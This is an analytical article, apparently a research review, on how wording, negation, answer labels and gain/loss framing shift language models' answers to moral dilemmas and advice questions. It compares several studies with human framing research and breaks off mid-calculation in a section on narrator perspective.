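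The models chose inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. The models also showed it in the collective action problems. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

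Omission bias is not a framing effect, because whether helping requires you to act is a fact about the situation. To help your roommate, you have to leave the call if you are already on it, but you only have to stay where you are if it hasn't started and you are sitting next to her. A preference for inaction can also be a moral view, such as that killing is worse than letting die.

To find a framing effect, one has to keep the situation the same and reverse the question. Cheung and colleagues did this in Study 2, with 474 new participants. Reversed questions can separate a yes–no bias from a bias towards inaction. In an invented example, a model says "no" to "Do you act?" 80% of the time and "no" to "Do you refrain from acting?" 50% of the time. It therefore chooses action 20% of the time on the first question and 50% on the second. The 30-point gap is its yes–no bias. It also leans towards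 inaction, because it chooses action only 35% of the time on average across the two questions.

Unlike people, most of the models had a bias towards "no". GPT-4o was the exception, according to a preprint by Cheung and colleagues. In Study 3, they found both biases again with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to 404 Media, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

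Whether two "no"s contradict each other depends on the exact question. 404 Media sums up the Reddit pairs as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA stands for "am I the asshole". Someone who thinks both courses are acceptable should say "no" to both. Two "no"s do contradict each other on the roommate questions, which ask what you do, because you must do one thing or the other. The human results also count against reading two "no"s as a way of saying that either option is fine. People answered the same dilemmas, and if that were the natural way to say it, their answers should have shown a larger gap.

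### Does chatbot training cause it?

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been pretrained on text. Meta had also post-trained the second for use as a chatbot, and researchers had further trained the third, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

Since Centaur also had further training, the result points to the content of chatbot training as the cause. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had induced the biases. In the abstract, the claim is only that they "likely arise" from this training. The comparison covers only one family of models, and pretrained models are often poor at answering questions. If a pretrained model's answers were close to random, it would show little bias of any kind. Centaur is therefore the more useful comparison,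 because it was trained to answer as people do in experiments.

### A preference for the word "no"

Huang tested ten newer models, in 23 configurations, on 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, nearly all of them word for word. The models said whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the rates of "yes" to these two questions, the bias is

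*y*₁ + *y*₂ − 1.

A model that treats approving and opposing as opposites scores 0, because its two rates add up to 1. A model that always answers "no" scores −1, and one that always answers "yes" scores +1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", so its two rates of "yes" added up to 0.09. Huang reversed the printed order and attributed −0.21 of this score to the position of the words. The remaining −0.70 could be a preference for the word "no" or for the negative verdict. To separate these, Huang had the letters A and B stand for "yes" and "no", and swapped which letter stood for which. The preference for one verdict over the other was then +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

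This is awkward for anyone who wants to defend the two "no"s. A model that was neutral about an action could reasonably deny both approving of it and opposing it. But it should then also choose whichever letter stands for "no" both times, and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Its answers followed the printed word. (The exact size of the bias is uncertain, because Huang could decode complete sets of answers for only 736 of 1,728 planned comparisons.)

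Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no overall bias. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions, but when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. This lean shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, not clearly different from zero, when Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it in the style of Cheung and colleagues instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose".

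Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's score towards zero by 0.70 and Claude Opus 5's by 0.28, but left Luna's overall score almost unchanged. Huang also let models state a decision in their own words instead of choosing "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other models then classified the answers and agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored. Nearly all the answers committed to one course of action, so the models' "no"s did not reflect a neutral view.

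A preference for "no" may not extend to other subjects. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards "no" regardless of whether it means agreement or disagreement. People in surveys lean the other way, towards agreeing. But Braun's published counts don't support this conclusion when one compares "Do you agree?" with "Do you disagree?". GPT-4o said "yes" to the first in 1,417 of 3,394 cases and to the second in 1,918. Its score on the measure above is therefore

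(1,417 + 1,918) / 3,394 − 1 ≈ −0.02.

The same calculation gives the other four models scores between +0.20 and +0.30, a lean towards "yes". Braun compared how often models answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" with how often they had picked the second of two options in a neutral question, although "no" here corresponds to the first option. The counts do show that the models rejected the first option more often when they had to agree or disagree with it than when they chose between two named options.

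### Sixteen models and four wordings

Elkins and Chun used statements instead of questions. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. A model reads a proposal, such as "He should rob the store", and answers "agree" or "disagree".

They tested eight models from US companies, four from Chinese companies and four small open models with one to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model saw each wording of each dilemma 30 times. Elkins and Chun flipped the answers to both negated wordings, so disagreement with them counts as endorsing the action. The rates of endorsement across all 14 dilemmas were:

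| Proposal | Small open | US | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do X | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do X | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should achieve the goal even if it means doing X | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not achieve the goal if it means doing X | 100% | 57% | 44% |

Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If P(*f*) is the rate of endorsement under wording *f*, then

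NSI = max P(*f*) − min P(*f*).

An index of 0 means the rate never changed, and 1 means it went from 0% to 100%. Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B scored highest, at 0.86, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 0.18. Size did not fully explain the scores, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

The index can't be negative, so random variation alone gives even a stable model a positive score. Elkins and Chun estimated this bias by simulating models with no framing effect. Subtracting it reduced Gemini 3 Flash's score to 0.07 but changed most others only slightly. A bigger problem is that the two longer wordings change more than polarity. They also mention a goal and add a condition, and few people would say "They should not save their daughter if it means robbing the store." Elkins and Chun therefore don't attribute the shifts these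 wordings produce to negation alone, but their index includes them.

### What the signed measure shows

The first two wordings form a polarity pair, and for these Elkins and Chun also calculate a signed measure. Write *p*₀ for the rate of agreement with "should" and *p*₁ for the rate of agreement with "should not". The measure is *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1, the same formula as Huang's with "agree" in place of "yes". To get *p*₁ from the table above, subtract the endorsement rate for "should not" from 100%:

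| | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.53 |
| US | 0.25 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.37 | 0.79 | +0.16 |

Using unrounded figures, Elkins and Chun report −0.54, −0.08 and +0.16. The small open models mostly rejected both statements, which looks much like the bias towards "no" in Cheung and colleagues' studies. Elkins and Chun explain it as blindness to negation, because a model that overlooked "not" would agree with both statements about equally often, as these models did on average, but a habit of answering "disagree" would produce the same averages.

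The robbery dilemma helps to separate these explanations. The small open models agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store and never agreed that he should not. If they had overlooked "not", they would have agreed with the second statement about half the time. In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that shelters probable terrorists and probable civilians. The same models had an endorsement rate of 100% under both "should" and "should not". By Elkins and Chun's definition of endorsement, this means that the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Those answers are consistent, although Elkins and Chun say that the models ignored the negation.

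An average near zero can also hide large shifts in opposite directions. The US models look almost coherent at −0.08. Yet on the robbery they agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" only 2% of the time, which gives

0.40 + 0.02 − 1 = −0.58.

On the medical dilemmas, the US and Chinese models together agreed with "should" statements 41% of the time and "should not" statements 93%, for a score of +0.34. A model that answered every statement by tossing a coin would score zero.

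### Is it coherent to reject both statements?

"He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" are contraries. They can't both be true, but both are false if robbing the store is permissible but not required. "He should rob the store" and "It is not the case that he should rob the store" are contradictories, so exactly one is true. In ordinary English, "should not" nearly always has the stronger meaning, that the act would be wrong.

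A consistent judge can therefore hold three views of an action:

| View of the action | "Should" | "Should not" | Signed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| Wrong | Disagree | Agree | 0 |
| Permissible but not required | Disagree | Disagree | −1 |

If such a judge considers a share *q* of the actions permissible but not required, the average score is −*q*. The small open models' score of −0.54 would fit a judge who finds roughly a quarter of the actions required, a quarter wrong and the rest optional. These views are not absurd for dilemmas chosen because they have no obvious answer, but they are surprisingly tolerant given that the dilemmas include cheating in an exam and planting evidence.

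The defence can explain negative scores but not positive ones, such as the Chinese models' +0.16 or the +0.34 on the medical dilemmas, because no consistent judge of this kind scores above zero. To score above zero, models have to agree at least sometimes that a person both should and should not do the same thing.

Elkins and Chun call this defence a "loophole" and say it is empty in practice. Two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the short explanation after each decision, and classified each response as supporting the action, opposing it, treating it as permissible but not required, expressing uncertainty or refusing to judge. Only one response fell into the "permissible" category.

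This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The prompt allowed only "agree" or "disagree", with no way to say that an action was optional. It also required models to take a side before giving their reasons. And the annotators classified one response at a time, although a belief that an action is optional shows most clearly when the answers to both versions of the question are read together. Someone who holds this belief might reject "should" because the repairman has no duty to rob, and reject "should not" because his daughter's need excuses him. An annotator could easily record the first answer as opposing the robbery and the second as supporting it.

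The annotators classed 12 responses as uncertain and 11 as refusals, so the format did not force every response into one of the two answers. A model could therefore have answered that robbing was acceptable but not required, and perhaps more would have if that judgement were common. But the prompt did little to elicit that answer. Offering "permissible but not required" as a third answer would test the defence directly. So would asking whether the act is permissible or not permissible, because those two statements can't both be false.

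### Decisions that don't match their explanations

The annotators' other findings are stronger evidence against the idea that the models hold tolerant views. Of the 102 responses that counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not support the action. In 25 of these, the model's view was that the action was wrong. Another eight were uncertain, five were refusals, and one was the response that called the action permissible.

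The 38% is the share of apparent endorsements that were false. The simple method counted 59% more supportive responses than the 64 the annotators found. The sample deliberately contained more of the negated wordings, where these errors were common, so the 38% doesn't apply to every model and wording. None of the nine apparent endorsements of "They should do X" was false, compared with 26 of 57 for the longest negated wording.

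A model might read "He should not rob the store", answer "disagree" and then explain that robbery is wrong. Taken literally, the answer implies that robbing the store is permissible, which contradicts the explanation. The model may have used "disagree" to reject the robbery rather than the sentence. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it put the sentence under the heading "proposal" and never said what the model should agree or disagree with. If so, the model's only mistake was in how it used "disagree", and its opinion of robbery didn't change with the wording.

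The small open models contradicted their own decisions in 32% of the responses the annotators read, compared with 4.5% for US models and 3% for Chinese ones. After correcting for the make-up of the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that models across all groups supported the action in 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not". This drop is much smaller than the small open models' jump from 24% to 77%, and in the opposite direction. The annotators found that only 32% to 36% of each group's responses to the negated wordings supported the action.

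These estimates rest on 198 responses out of about 27,000, and the explanations are an imperfect guide to what a model "really" judged. A model that writes its decision first may produce a respectable reason afterwards that played no part in the decision. But if the explanation contradicted the decision, someone asking for advice would read both and be confused, and a program that read only the decision would record the wrong view.

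### Swapping the labels

Questions that offer two courses of action avoid "yes" and "no" but can create a similar problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an experiment by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had reported that most models, like people, preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

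Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using 50,000 dilemmas. They then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences about whom to spare almost entirely reversed. When they kept the original labels but put "Case 2" first, the model strongly favoured "Case 1" whatever that case contained.

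A habit like this can look like a moral preference. Suppose the young survive more often in "Case 1" than in "Case 2". A model that tends to choose "Case 1" because of its label will then appear to favor the young. Oh and Demberg found such imbalances in Takemoto's dilemmas. When they balanced the features across the two labels, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions.

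Oh and Demberg had to discard answers such as "I cannot choose between the two cases", though they consider this a good response in principle. It may be the best one if a model's values don't rank one case above the other, but it can't be counted in a test that accepts only two labels. They also found that models were highly accurate across prompt variations when a scenario involved no conflict between values, so the labels seem to matter most when a moral choice is hard.

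### What could an asker's polarity reveal?

The direction of a question might be more informative than the label on an option, which gives no information about whom to save. The direction can hint at which way the asker is leaning, as the nurse's question might. An adviser who gave that leaning some weight would say "yes" more often to both versions of a question, producing a positive score on the signed measure. The Chinese models' score of +0.16 has the sign this explanation predicts, but the scores of the small open models (−0.54) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.91) have the opposite sign.

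A bias towards "no" would be justified only if people asked about an option mainly when there is a case against it. This is possible, since people usually ask whether they may leave a call only when something is keeping them there, and people who post on r/AmItheAsshole have usually done something that another person objected to. A question about X would then be weak evidence against X. But none of these experiments tested whether people phrase their questions this way, and the explanation would have to hold for questions about staying as well as leaving.

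The size of the shifts is less of an obstacle. If the reasons on each side are almost balanced, a weak clue is enough to reverse a decision. Huang found that the gaps between paired questions were largest when a model had rated the two courses of action about equally, and disappeared when it rated one much higher. So even the 33.7-point gap in Study 3 could come from wording that carries little information. But a meaningless habit would also have the most influence when the two options are close.

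Huang's use of letters as answer labels provides a better test. Replacing "yes" and "no" with A and B doesn't change the question or what it reveals about the person asking, so a model that was drawing an inference from the question should show the same shift. Sonnet 4.5's bias came almost entirely from the word and its position, so inference can't explain it. Luna still leaned towards the affirmative verdict when the answers were letters, and inference could be part of the reason.

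Human answers also count against the inference. People know from experience why others ask "Should I leave?" and not "Should I stay?", and if the wording gave them much evidence about what to do, their answers should depend on it. In Cheung and colleagues' everyday dilemmas, people's answers to the two wordings differed by less than five points. The version of Llama trained only on human text did not show the bias either, although it had the best chance to pick up the same conventions without any chatbot training.

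## What happens when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost?

Comparing gain and loss wordings avoids one problem with reversed questions. The question and answer labels stay the same whether the prompt counts survivors or deaths, so a habit of saying "no" can't explain why a model chooses differently. But "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" may not describe the same programme, and one of the main experiments on models doesn't compare two descriptions of the same outcome.

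### Six models and four threats

The outbreak was one of four topics in Chandramouli and Gernand's test of GPT-4.1. The others were a storm threatening 600 units of city equipment, a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest, and a $600,000 reserve fund at risk. The safe option always saves a third of what is at risk, while the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is 1 in 3 for the outbreak and the storm, and unknown but plausibly between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

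Every topic had both a gain and a loss wording, so differences between topics can't be mistaken for an effect of wording. Six models made 11,519 choices in total. There were seven cards, each with a line about both options, and a model could read either none of them or up to two, three or four before choosing.

| | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
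|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, this gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

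Gaps were smaller with cards in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the format also changed. Without cards, a model answered straight away, while with cards it first chose what to read and then answered in a second turn. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that this change may account for part of the drop, so the result doesn't show that information makes models less sensitive to wording.

The cards also gave mostly reasons against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, they revealed that it would take effect about two weeks late and might have unknown side effects. Those reasons could lead a model that leaned towards the gamble under the loss wording to choose the safe option instead. That alone could shrink the gap between the two wordings, since models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording.

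Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the task to 198 students. When students had read at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording. But they always saw the outbreak and the fund, described only as gains, before the storm and the wildfire, described only as losses. The difference, 19 points before rounding, could therefore come partly from the topics or their order, so it is not a fair basis for judging the models.

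### Do reasoning models resist framing?

None of the six models reasoned before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that another study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), had found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. That study gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles for money. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like someone seeking the highest average payoff. Their choices depended little on which gamble came first, whether the amounts were gains or losses, or whether they had to explain their choice.

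Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were sensitive to all three and more sensitive than people to the switch between gains and losses. Comparisons within families of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. The maths version of Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, came much closer to maximising its average payoff than the ordinary chat version.

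However, the gain and loss versions of the gambles had different outcomes, so description invariance doesn't require any particular relation between the two choices. In one pair, the gain version was a choice between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500, and the loss version was a choice between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500.

The measure of consistency is also unusual. Write *p*(gain) for how often someone takes the gamble when the amounts are winnings, and *p*(loss) for how often they take it when the amounts are losses. For each pair, the score is

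1 − |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|.

Someone who maximises their average payoff takes the gamble on the win, which is worth $4,000 on average, and accepts the certain loss. This gives *p*(gain) = 1 and *p*(loss) = 0, and a score of 1. Someone who takes the certain win and gambles on the loss also scores 1, although this is the pattern that prospect theory predicts and the one that made the disease problem famous. A cautious person who always takes the certain amount scores 0, although expected utility theory allows that choice.

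A high score therefore shows that a chooser's preferences reverse when winnings become losses, not that the chooser is unaffected by wording. This may partly explain why people scored higher than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

Another reason not to apply these results to the outbreak is that one gamble in each pair has a better average payoff, so a model can choose by calculating. The same calculation gives a tie for the two outbreak options, so the choice between them has to depend on something else.

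### The same probability in high-stakes advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether reasoning removes the effect. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The positive version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the negative version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario had positive, negative and neutral versions, with chances of success of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

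The advice differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change, in 1,301 of 2,153 cases, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was nearly always less favourable under the loss wording. Models also rated the same action as riskier under the loss wording, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

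Reasoning models also changed their advice when the wording changed. GPT-5 did so in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues had found insensitive to framing, in 32.6%. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice most often (63.3%) and Qwen3-VL least often (21.6%). To measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller set of prompts three times on three of the models. Even at temperature zero, answers to an identical prompt differed in 7.1% of comparisons, but answers to the two wordings differed in 34.3%.

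Stating both probabilities cut the changes in advice to 6.7% of cases, but it also turned both versions into the same sentence, which gave the action a 60% chance of leading to a positive outcome and a 40% chance of not doing so. The remaining 6.7% is what one would expect from sending an identical prompt twice, so the drop doesn't show that models treat complete descriptions consistently. Stating both probabilities is a practical way to prevent the effect, but it can't show why the effect occurs. When Zhang and colleagues kept the two wordings and told the models to rely on the underlying probabilities, the advice still changed in 22.8% of cases.

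These shifts are harder to excuse as permissible choices than the shifts in the outbreak problem. Someone whose values don't rank either programme above the other can choose either, but "uncertain" and "no" are conflicting judgements about the same action. If the wording carries no information, at least one of them is wrong.

The wording may well carry some information, however. A person who writes that their investment has a 40% chance of not paying off, rather than a 60% chance of paying off, might be having doubts. The prompts leave out so much, including how much the person could lose, that even a weak hint might reasonably affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues themselves say variation can be justified when context or preferences are missing.

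### Half of the sure option is missing

The psychologist Anton Kühberger noticed that the disease problem gives both possible results of the gamble, but gives only the number saved or only the number who die for the sure programme. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023), he argues that framing effects show how well people's judgement adapts to circumstances, rather than simply that people are irrational.

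McKenzie and colleagues report that the framing effect disappeared when Kühberger (1995) completed the description by adding what would happen to everyone else. He also found that the effect reversed when the description of the sure programme gave only what would not happen. People were then more willing to gamble after reading that 400 people would not be saved than after reading that 200 would not die. Whether a description mentions the people who live or the people who die can therefore matter more than whether it says "saved" or "die".

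DeKay and Dou turned this into a simple scoring rule. An option scores +1 if its description includes only the good part of the result, −1 if it includes only the bad part and 0 if it includes both. The attraction of the gamble is its own score minus the score of the sure option:

- "Saved" wording: 0 − 1 = −1, which favours the sure programme.
- "Die" wording: 0 − (−1) = +1, which favours the gamble.
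- Both options complete: 0 − 0 = 0, whichever words are used.

The rule predicted people's choices well, but some framing effect always remained, even with complete descriptions. Only 97 people had seen these complete versions, so DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults and aimed to give complete descriptions to 480 of them. The effect persisted even with complete descriptions, so missing information seems to explain only part of the framing effect in people.

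Even where an incomplete description of the outcome explains a shift in choices, it may not justify the shift. Anyone who knows that 600 people are at risk can work out that 400 will die if exactly 200 are saved. The incomplete description gives a reader good reason to choose differently only if the reader can doubt what happens to the people it leaves out.

### "At least 200"

If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved" and "400 will die" as "at least 400 will die", the sure programme saves 200 or more people under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second. That difference would justify the usual choices.

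*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which Mandel asked people how they had read the number in a problem much like the disease problem, but with 600 people at risk in a war zone. Of those who saw the usual half-descriptions, 64% said they had read it as "at least" and 30% as "exactly", and only the "at least" group showed a framing effect. With complete descriptions, 24% chose "at least", 59% chose "exactly", and the effect disappeared.

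Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. If the "at least" reading causes the effect, adding the word "exactly" should remove it. In the blog post *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), the researchers Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson tested this with about 98 people per condition, compared with Mandel's 38, and still found a strong effect. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, also found a strong effect using the German word for "exactly". Participants chose the sure option 51.9% of the time under the "saved" wording and 34.6% of the time under the "die" wording.

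Mandel's participants also said how they had read the number immediately after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. Claus and Walch cite an experiment that put other tasks between the choice and the question about the reading. In that experiment, 79% of people said they had read the numbers as exact, and these people also showed a framing effect.

McKenzie and colleagues add that people show similar framing effects in gambles for money, where it isn't plausible to read a sure gain as "at least" the stated amount. On balance, some people probably read the number as a minimum, but the framing effect doesn't depend on that reading.

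### Is it good that 400 people will die?

In *Framing, scales, and human rationality*, the linguist Bart Geurts argues that the two wordings differ in meaning even if the numbers are exact. If two phrases mean the same thing, swapping one for the other shouldn't change the meaning of a longer sentence. But "It's good that 200 people will be saved" is a reasonable thing to say, and "It's good that 400 people will die" is monstrous. Geurts uses the meaning of words like "good" to explain framing effects, and concludes that these effects are evidence *for* human rationality.

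An experiment by Claus and Walch supports the idea that people's choices depend on how they evaluate the outcomes as well as on the arithmetic. They compared the German equivalents of "up to 200 people will be saved" and "at most 200 people will be saved". Both set the same limit, but "at most" draws attention to the people who won't be saved. With "up to", people chose the sure option more often under the "saved" wording than under the "die" wording, as usual, but "at most" reversed this pattern.

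McKenzie and colleagues reply that it is unclear why a difference in meaning should matter to a rational chooser if the information is the same. This seems right. A health minister can think it good that 200 people will live and terrible that 400 will die under the same programme, but neither thought helps the minister decide whether to gamble instead. Geurts's argument helps explain why the wording sways people, but it is much weaker as a reason to think the wording should sway them.

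### Both programmes share a frame

The usual argument that wording should matter is information leakage, meaning that a speaker's choice of words tells the listener something about the situation. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established this for problems like this one, where both programmes are described in the same terms. If officials talk about deaths, a listener may infer that the outbreak is worse than usual or that the officials are pessimistic. Either inference makes both programmes look worse and gives no obvious reason to prefer the gamble.

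Kühberger's observation suggests one way the wording could still favour the gamble. Both programmes are described in the same terms, but only the sure one's description leaves out part of the outcome. An official who likes the sure programme might mention only the people it saves, and one who dislikes it might mention only the people it doesn't. A listener could then infer from the omission which programme the official recommends. This explanation needs evidence about how officials actually describe such programmes. It also predicts no framing effect when the descriptions are complete, but DeKay found one.

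### What fits the models' choices?

Chandramouli and Gernand's cards provide a rough test of whether missing information explains the models' shifts. The "Benefits" card restates what the safe option keeps, and the "Worst case" card restates what it loses, so a model that reads both has a complete description under either wording. GPT-4.1's results seem to support the missing-information explanation. It opened "Benefits" in 12% of runs with two cards and 82% with four, and its framing gap fell from 11 points to 4.

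GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. With four cards, it opened "Worst case" in 95% of runs and "Benefits" in 86%, so it opened both in at least 81%. Its gap was still 66 points, larger than with no cards, so missing information can't explain most of it. Qwen3 also opened "Benefits" more often as the limit rose from two cards to four, and its gap grew from 2 points to 10.

Nobody has reported asking these models whether they read "200" as "at least 200". That reading could explain some of the gaps found without cards, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's choices when the cards it was shown accounted for all 600 people. It also does little to explain the shifts in advice that Zhang and colleagues found, because the numbers there are probabilities of success and failure.

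The simplest explanation for both experiments is that models respond to whether a description emphasises something good or bad. In the outbreak problem, bad wording makes the sure option less attractive than a gamble that still offers some hope. In the advice experiment, it makes a single action look riskier. This explanation is close to DeKay and Dou's scoring rule, with an added effect of the words themselves, and it describes the pattern without justifying it. For the outbreak problem, the only proposed defence that both fits the models' choices and gives a good reason for them is the view that either programme is permissible. For the advice experiment, leakage remains a serious possibility, because the wording applies to only one option and could reveal the user's doubts.

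### Have the models seen this problem before?

The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles, often along with the choices most people make. A model might have learned from these that the sure programme goes with "saved" and the gamble with "die", and might reproduce that pattern without comparing the options.

The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o give some reason to suspect this. With cards, almost all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak with the "die" wording. Without that topic, GPT-4.1's gap was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's at most 3. But the outbreak is also the only topic in which people die, so the models may have been reacting to the deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation is right.

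Familiarity explains the other models' choices less well. With cards, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option in 40 of 90 runs when the outbreak was worded as deaths, but in only 19 of 90 when the reserve fund was worded as losses. Llama 4 Maverick chose it equally often for the outbreak and the storm, in 46 of 90 runs each. But all four topics keep the famous numbers, with 600 at risk and 200 kept or 400 lost, so a model could recognise the structure even in a story about a storm. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios don't have this structure, and the wording still affected all seven models they tested. Memory of one famous problem can't explain that result, though it could still enlarge the effect in the outbreak. DeKay's version, in which a disease threatens 3,000 people and the gamble has a 2/5 chance of success, would be a better test because it keeps the deaths but changes the numbers.

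Even if familiarity explains the outbreak results, it doesn't make them more rational. Training on text that says most people choose the gamble when outcomes are described as deaths teaches a model how people choose, not which programme is better.

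## Do models treat the narrator's voice as evidence?

The disease problem has no particular narrator, but when people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, they were usually involved in it and would like to hear that they were right. An adviser might therefore learn something about what happened from who is speaking and how they talk about themselves.

People routinely look for self-serving motives when deciding which statements to trust, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* According to research cited in *Under the Influence* (2026), a Bayesian extension of the Rational Speech Act model best accounts for how much people rely on an adviser. Discounting what an interested party says can therefore be sound. It is less clear that language models change their verdicts for this reason.

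### Rewriting 2,939 disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their posts from the first three months of 2025, partly to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or said that they needed more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the four, wrote 11 edited versions of each post:

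- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two point-of-view edits removed all signs of the Reddit forum. One kept the first person and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the story neutrally about "the main person".
- Six persuasive edits added a sentence meant to make the narrator look guilty or innocent, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

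A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

| | Surface | Point of view | Persuasive | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

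The noise floor here, 8.3%, is the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous. When three runs split two to one, only two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two runs of the same prompt would differ in roughly 8.3% × ⅔ ≈ 5.5% of cases. Surface edits change the model's judgment slightly more often than that, and persuasive edits about twice as often. Only point-of-view edits have an effect far above the noise for every model.

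### How much comes from the voice itself?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative. But even the first-person version, which keeps the narrator's voice, flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

The edits changed the labels as well as the voice. For the original posts, the models used the forum's own labels to say whether the narrator was "the asshole", but for the rewritten posts they chose from labels about who was "at fault". These standards differ, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but hardly an asshole. (The third-person prompt mixed the two, pairing a question about whether the main person was the asshole with labels about fault.) Some of the flips may therefore be correct answers to a different question.

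A comparison between the two rewritten versions would come closer to isolating the voice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't report how often their verdicts differed, but the published rates set a lower limit. Whenever the third-person version flipped a verdict and the first-person version didn't, the two rewrites must have received different verdicts. This happened in at least

27.3% − 21.3% = 6%

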